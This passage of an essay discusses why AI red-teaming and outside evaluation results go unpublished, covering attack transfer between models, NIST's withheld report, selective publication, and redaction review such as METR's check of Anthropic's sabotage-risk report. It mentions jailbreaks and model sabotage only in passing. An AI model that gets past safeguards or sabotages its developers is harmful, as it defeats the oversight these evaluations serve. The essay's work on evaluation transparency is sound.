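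That transfer rate is a good reason not to publish the strongest attacks, because an attack may still work on a competitor's model after Anthropic has fixed the flaw in its own. It is also a reason for developers to share more with each other. Under this arrangement, OpenAI doesn't receive the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, although many of them would probably have worked on OpenAI's models. The two government institutes can see the overlap and could warn the affected companies. But if the developers shared everything, each could study its rivals' weaknesses, which might make them less willing to enter the contest.

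Private contests produce even less public evidence. Kahn reports that Gray Swan tests models without safeguards only in its private contests. Evidence about what those models can do therefore goes to the companies that commissioned the tests.

### Results that never appeared

Governments also withhold results. NIST did not publish the report on its 2024 red-teaming exercise at the CAMLIS conference. The Decoder, citing a WIRED investigation, reported that NIST held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The sources for this motive were anonymous, so it is less certain than the fact that the report wasn't published.

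The report apparently also found some categories in NIST's own list of AI risks too vague to use. Other organisers were using the same list at the time and could have avoided the problem had they known. This kind of finding carries no security risk, so the usual reasons for secrecy don't explain why NIST withheld it.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose a company commissions 20 outside tests, and ten find a serious problem. The company lets the testers publish nine of the ten reassuring reports and three of the ten worrying ones. Only a quarter of the 12 published reports describe a serious problem, although half of the tests found one. If the company had announced all 20 tests in advance, readers would at least know that eight reports were missing and that the true share could be from 15% to 55%.

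This can happen even if the company doesn't intend it. Lawyers may take longer to review an unfavourable report, or an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its report without being asked. A firm that sells security testing has the opposite incentive. It gets more attention for breaking a famous model than for failing to, so its published results may make AI systems look less safe than they are.

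A company's silence about results is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed the results of its biology bounties. It could be hiding a bad result, but it might also still be grading or not want to encourage attackers.

### When secrecy is worth its cost

Keeping an attack secret is most justified when the company has not yet fixed it and a reader could cause serious harm by copying it, as with an unfixed jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon. Testers and companies also have to keep test questions secret, because a developer could train a model on published questions and raise its score without making it safer.

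These reasons apply much more to prompts, answers and questions than to the number of testers, the hours they spent, the version they tested or the number who succeeded. Organisers could publish those details without giving attackers much help, although an attacker who learned that 200 people had failed might choose another target. Time limits, such as the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues suggest, can also reduce the drawbacks of secrecy. An automatic deadline would work well for a flaw that only one company has to fix, but badly for an attack that works on a dozen models, some of which people have already downloaded.

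Trade secrets are a harder case because the public can't judge how valuable they are. One solution is to let a trusted outsider read the hidden text and comment on the decision to hide it. METR did this in 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It read the redacted text, concluded that the redactions were justified on balance, and confirmed that the public version marked them accurately. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to hide something embarrassing.

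A short statement about whether redactions removed important evidence can help too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without revealing confidential information, that one sentence lets readers distinguish this report from the November study of Anthropic, where the missing evidence was central.

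Under Transluce's agreement, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive the complete findings, including whatever OpenAI removes from the public report. The committee can ask questions that the public can't, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. But the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so it isn't the outside check that a government institute with the same findings would be. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which would make it easier to compare evaluators' access.
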